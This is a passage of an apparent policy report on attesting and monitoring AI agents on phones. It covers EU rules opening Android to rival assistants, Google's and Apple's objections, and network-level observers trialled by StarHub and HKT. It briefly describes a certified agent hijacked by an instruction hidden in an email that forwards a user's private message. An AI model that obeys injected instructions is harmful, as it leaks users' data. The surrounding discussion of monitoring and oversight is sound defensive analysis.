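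GrapheneOS replies that Play Integrity and App Attest exist to stop people from using hardware and software that Google and Apple haven't approved. In a post that Tsai quotes, it predicts that the two services will "increasingly lock out hardware and OS competition". Banks and government services are their main adopters.

The EU's age-verification project has run into the same dispute. Users of its software can prove they are old enough without giving their name or date of birth. To stop people copying the proof-of-age credentials, the project requires keys in protected hardware, and its documentation lists Play Integrity and App Attest as ways to verify the phone and the app. Critics object that this shuts out Linux, modified versions of Android and apps that people compile themselves. They also object to making a European public service dependent on two American companies.

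Hardware-backed keys give a bank real protection, and it doesn't need Google's list of approved systems to get it, because it can accept GrapheneOS's published boot keys directly. But anyone can publish a boot key, and few banks could judge whether the system behind it is secure, so most would probably leave the decision to Google.

Behavioural attestation would make that decision harder. The bank would have to trust the operating system to record everything an agent does, as well as to start up correctly. A small project like GrapheneOS would need to build an observer and persuade banks that it misses nothing. Google would have a conflict of interest, because its observer would produce evidence about assistants that compete with Gemini.

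### The Commission's measures for Android

The European Commission has already intervened in who may run an agent on Android. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the features that Android controls. A Commission decision of 16 July 2026 set out what this means for AI assistants. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, including screen automation, AppFunctions, data that apps store on the phone, live input from the microphone, camera and screen, and permission to work in the background.

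The Commission reasons that an assistant can't compete with Gemini if only Gemini can act in other apps. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones. Google must open the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The decision is legally binding, although this type of proceeding can't lead to fines (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

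Users must consent before an assistant gets access. Google may also require the assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards for five sensitive features. The features are screen automation, actions through AppFunctions, control of system settings, centralised access to app data, and suggestions based on the user's context. Both Google and independent certifiers will assess assistants. Google must publish final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks.

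This certification happens before the agent starts work. An assistant that passed in May could still follow an instruction hidden in an email in June. Signed evidence of its actions could show whether it continued to meet the standards. But if Google collected that evidence, it would get a detailed record of how people use its competitors' assistants.

The decision might also affect who gets an observer. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must offer it to competitors at the same time. So if Google built signed action records into screen automation for Gemini, it would arguably have to provide them for other assistants too.

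### Google's objections

Google's security executives object to three parts of the decision. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, argue that:

- **Microphone, camera and screen data** should be among the features that require certification. Under the decision, any app can have continuous access to them, which is what makers of malware want.
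- **Users can bypass certification** and give an uncertified app powers such as screen automation. Scammers often talk people into changing settings of this sort.
- **Outside certifiers** could approve an app without any oversight by Google or the phone's manufacturer. Google wants the final say on approval, suspension and revocation.

The objection about the microphone and screen is the strongest. The Commission requires the same user consent for competitors as for Google, but consent is weak protection against a scammer who is on the phone telling the user what to tap. A scammer could talk the user through the bypass in the same way. A bank would also need to know whether an agent was certified or the user had let it in through the bypass.

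The objection about certifiers is weaker. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, points out that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm.

The same analysis criticises the decision for giving Google too much control. Google may require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but that is harder to test than whether an app has a certain permission. The Commission was stricter with Apple in an earlier decision, where it held that a platform can't exclude competitors just because it doesn't trust them.

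In its response, written before the final decision, Apple criticises a draft from April. Its objection that the draft relied only on consent screens no longer applies, because the final version added certification. Apple instead proposes a trusted agent, built into the operating system, that would receive requests from other companies' assistants and carry out the authorised ones. This agent would be very well placed to observe the assistants' actions, because every action would pass through it. But on Android, Google would then control both the evidence about competing assistants and what they could do.

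### StarHub's SIM-based identities

An observer in the mobile network would not depend on Google or Apple in the same way. Computer Weekly's *StarHub to trial SIM-based IDs for governing AI agents* describes how StarHub, a Singapore telecoms company, plans to give every agent on a phone its own identity through the SIM card. StarHub expects to see which servers each agent contacts, what data it shares and which prompts it uses. AI models would monitor this activity, and StarHub could cut off an agent that misbehaved. The company is also talking to insurers about covering losses from data leaks.

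Malware on the phone can't switch off equipment in StarHub's network. But StarHub would normally see only encrypted data going to the messaging company's usual server, so it would need the prompts to notice that the agent had forwarded the doctor's message. It is unclear how StarHub would get them without help from the agent or the operating system. If it did, it could read the user's request and the emails her agent had read.

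StarHub was still at the proof-of-concept stage when it announced trials for mid-summer 2026. It does not appear to have published results since or confirmed that the trials began.

HKT, a Hong Kong telecoms group, is trying a narrower version. *HKT Payment joins regulatory sandbox for AI identity verification* (2026), a Vietnam Investment Review article carrying a company announcement from August, reports that regulators selected HKT's payments arm for a pilot that ties each agent to a verified person or business. The pilot uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep personal details private. A bank could use this to find out who is responsible for an agent, but the identity would be valid for both ticket purchases, because the hijacked agent still belongs to the same customer.
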